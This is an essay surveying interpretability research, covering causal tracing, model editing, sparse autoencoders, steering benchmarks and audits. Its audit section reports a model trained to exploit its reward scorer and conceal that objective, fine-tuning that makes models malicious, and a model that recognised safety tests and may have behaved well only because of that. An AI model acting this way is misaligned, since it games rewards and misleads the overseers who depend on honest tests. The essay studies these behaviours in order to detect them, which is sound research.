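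Meng's group had also developed ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They usually edited layer 6 of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, because tracing located facts, on average, in the early and middle layers. Many individual facts, however, seemed to be elsewhere. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and tried editing each one at several layers. If location matters, an edit should work better at a layer where tracing finds the fact.

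A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

These percentages make tracing look worse than they should, because ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, leaving little variation for location to explain. But the conclusion also held for other editing methods, a second model and other measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and across all these tasks and methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation.

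They suggested that an edit in one layer can override the contributions of other layers, much as the second paint booth covers the work of the first. This is plausible because all layers add to the same residual stream, but they didn't test it. They also concluded that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing shows where information about a fact travels while the model runs, whereas an editor needs to know where changing the weights will work best. So the failure doesn't show that tracing was wrong about where the information travels. It does mean that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is located, although many researchers had used edits this way.

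Later studies differ on how much location matters. In 2024, Phillip Guo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which components to edit. When they rephrased the question or tried to retrain the model on the old fact, edits to the components that look up the fact held up better than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. In 2025, Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues found that researchers could make a model forget something by changing quite different sets of weights, so forgetting did not depend on changing the weights that supposedly stored it. The findings are compatible because many edits may change the answer to one question, even if fewer of them still work when the question is rephrased.

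### Recognising a harmful request

Sparse autoencoders were meant to provide a more general tool, a dictionary of the model's concepts that anyone could use for many tasks. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well such a dictionary recognised when a user wanted help with something harmful, compared with a linear probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives a score but no explanation.

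They trained both on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and the test used different jailbreaks from the training set. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

Smith and colleagues found that the sparse autoencoder did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. They had expected it to do better, because a rule that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidents of the training data. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent from the sparse autoencoder could fit even the training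 data. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstruction left out information. A linear probe that read the reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts. Further training the autoencoder on conversations reduced this gap to 0.039. After these and other disappointing results, the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

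Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not have won. In his view, the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when limited to a few concepts, not whether the dictionary is right. Another reader added that "harmful intent" is a human category, and that a fairer test would be to predict something the model does, such as refusing. Both points weaken the result as evidence against the decomposition, but they don't help anyone who wanted to use it to catch harmful requests. The autoencoder also loses information in reconstruction, which is a fault whatever the task.

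The latents did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found such flaws with latents, but then got similar results from simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

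### Making a model talk about something

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods of detecting a concept in text and of steering a model, which means getting it to bring the concept into its answers. They used 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

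score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is zero, the whole score is zero, as when a model mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question.

| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.62 |
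| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The concepts came from published descriptions of the autoencoders' own latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to match it, but these latents still did badly. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick a better latent for each concept, detection rose to 0.92 while steering stayed about the same.

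The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and nearly the worst for steering. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a concept c adds to only one of two activations, while something unrelated, n, adds to both:

x₁ = c + n, x₂ = n

The best detector is x₁ − x₂, which equals c exactly, so a probe learns the direction (1, −1). But the concept moves the activations along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction also lowers x₂, which may affect later layers as a change in n would. The difference between average activations with and without the concept is (1, 0), because n averages out. This may be one reason steering with the difference in averages worked better than steering with the probe, although both methods detected concepts equally well.

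Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that *AxBench* had been unfair to sparse autoencoders. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". For each forum, they kept the 50 best latent-tag matches that passed their checks and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but worse than a prompt.

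The comparison somewhat favors the selected latents. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that the concepts were easier, and the best 50 matches are not a random sample. But latents the method selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their old labels. The poor scores in *AxBench* therefore seem to reflect the choice of latents as well as the autoencoder. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering for products, because it damages the model in a controlled way, but they value it as a test of whether a latent's label is right.

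### Audits and planted flaws

Prompting is hard to beat when the user knows what to ask for. Explanation by parts should be more useful to people who don't know what is wrong with a model, or who can't collect examples of the problem. Researchers can test this by giving a model a flaw on purpose and asking others to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, partly by using sparse autoencoders, and the team that could only talk to the model did not. However, Marks later wrote that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to the autoencoders. The experiment is therefore good evidence that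 auditors benefit from more access, but weaker evidence that they need to break the model into parts.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. In the same year as *AxBench*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared latents before and after this training and found one for a "toxic persona". Its activity helped to predict which models had become malicious. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a malicious one behave better. The same latent could therefore be used to explain, predict and change behavior, whereas the linear probe in *AxBench* could not be used for all three.

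Developers have also used internal evidence before releasing a model. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model often recognised safety tests as tests, so it may have behaved well only for that reason. When researchers suppressed representations related to fake or suspicious situations, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Behavioural tests alone could hardly have resolved the concern that behaviour in tests was misleading. But suppressing these representations may affect more than the model's recognition of tests, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret.

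Knowing what a part does sometimes lets people change a system even when no suitable training examples exist. In 2024, Marks and others studied a classifier that guessed from a biography which of two professions a person had. It relied on gender because all its training examples of one profession were men and all those of the other were women. The researchers removed the latents that a person judged to be about gender, without using examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, which Marks took to mean that the task was easier than he had thought. He still expects parts to be most useful where nobody can collect the data that a simpler method would need.

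In 2026, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader test. They built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with implanted flaws, and had an AI agent investigate them. Tools that examine the model's internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only prompt the model and return its answers. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent, so part of the difficulty may be in using the evidence a tool finds.

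### What researchers should aim for

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires explaining how a whole system is functionally organised. Most explainable AI methods are narrow and show, for example, which words or pixels influenced one decision. Engineers also need to know how a system will behave in untested situations, and they can't test every possible input.

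One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in new cases. Highlighting the label as the cause of the mistake would not explain why it affected the classification. Kästner and Crook point out that a similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner would be dangerous. They want "holistic" explanations, which cover a system's entire functional structure, and expect researchers to reach them by decomposition and localisation.

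The CLIP example supports a more modest conclusion than theirs. Understanding one group of neurons was enough to predict a class of mistakes, without an account of the rest of the model. But knowing about those neurons would not have shown that CLIP had no other weaknesses of the same kind.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that complete accounts of large models are possible. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough to understand must leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases that matter most for safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that disappointed after raising hopes. They prefer representation engineering, which uses patterns of activity across many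 neurons to detect and change traits such as honesty.

The point about rare cases is strong, but it applies to any short description, including one in terms of high-level patterns. Meteorologists also divide the atmosphere into parts, using cells of air many kilometres wide instead of molecules, so the analogy supports choosing larger parts rather than doing without them. The measured results don't clearly favour the alternative either. Linear artificial tomography, a method from the paper that introduced representation engineering, detected concepts in *AxBench* about as well as sparse autoencoders did and was slightly worse at steering.

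In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind proposed judging interpretability research by its usefulness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how they moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They measure progress on tasks that stand in for those problems. They recommend starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. Nanda had already told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

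Usefulness on a chosen task is easier to measure than understanding, which is both an advantage of this approach and the main objection to it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that researchers who measure both will end up pursuing only the task score. One reader replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. That is true, but many ideas whose uses were equally unpredictable led to nothing, and the reply doesn't explain how to choose which ones to fund. Measuring usefulness in the harmful-intent experiment corrected an untested expectation, but if Marks is right, it revealed little about whether the dictionary was correct.

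Others still want to understand models completely. Leo Gao, whose team trained the weight-sparse transformers, argued in December 2025 that complete understanding matters most when competing explanations predict the same behaviour, as they would for an honest model and one that is only pretending to be honest. In an essay that year, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Apart from controlling models, he also wants explanations that would advance science. Models have become good at predicting properties of proteins and DNA, but biologists often can't understand the patterns behind those predictions, and the science would advance only if those patterns were explained.

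Marks takes a position between these. He thinks that if interpretability is going to be useful at all, vague and approximate versions should be useful already, and that exhaustive accuracy may not add much. This is reasonable for finding a flaw or removing a known bias, but much less so for showing that a model has no dangerous capacity.

### From some circuits to the whole model

Some researchers hoped to establish safety by listing everything a model represents and checking that nothing on the list is dangerous, a plan known as "enumerative safety". A circuit shows at least one way a model can do something, but researchers need to know about all of the model's parts to show that it can't do something else, such as plan a dangerous chemical synthesis.

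A list of parts can fit the data well overall and still be incomplete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but either way, a dangerous capacity that a model rarely uses would contribute little to the variance.

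The unexplained remainder also needs a limit that holds for every input. Suppose the known parts always make a safe answer's logit 8 higher than a harmful one's. If the rest of the network can never shift this difference by more than 5, the safe answer's logit will always be at least 3 higher. An average shift of 0.5 doesn't guarantee this, because the shift could be 10 on one input in 20 and zero on the others. Most published scores for circuits and autoencoders are averages.

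In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. The better they understood how a model worked, the shorter they could make the proof. But their shorter proofs guaranteed less accuracy, and small errors with no pattern added up, which they expected to be a serious obstacle in larger models.

*The Limited Upside of Interpretability* argues that the best way to predict a complex agent may be to run it in its actual environment. This may be right for exact predictions, but showing that something cannot happen sometimes requires less testing. An engineer can prove from a calculator's construction that it never displays a letter, without running every sum. However, nobody has found a comparably simple fact about the construction of language models that rules out most harmful capacities.

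Testing more prompts helps only a little with rare cases. If a hidden behaviour appears on one prompt in a million, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a prompt. A part that was inactive on all of them might still produce the behaviour.

Even a complete list of a model's parts, all of them harmless, would not show that the model lacks a dangerous capacity, because harmless parts can combine to produce one. Knowing chemistry, planning a procedure and correcting mistakes all have innocent uses, but together they may be enough to plan the synthesis of a dangerous compound. The number of combinations to check is large even for a small language model. Bushnaq and colleagues divided one into about 10,000 pieces, which form some 50 million pairs. A model that writes down its reasoning and reads it back can also carry out a long procedure that no single pass through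 its layers contains. Tools and further training can add capacities too, so a claim that a model lacks a capacity has to state the conditions under which that is true.

For now, auditors can support a weaker claim, that they looked for a flaw and would probably have found it. Suppose one model in ten has a certain flaw, and auditors find it in 75 per cent of the models where someone has planted it, with no false alarms. If they find accidental flaws just as often, a clean audit lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 10 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. If they find accidental flaws only half as often, the chance falls to about 6.5 per cent. Auditors can measure how often they find planted flaws, but to measure how often they find accidental ones, they would need to know which ordinary models have them.
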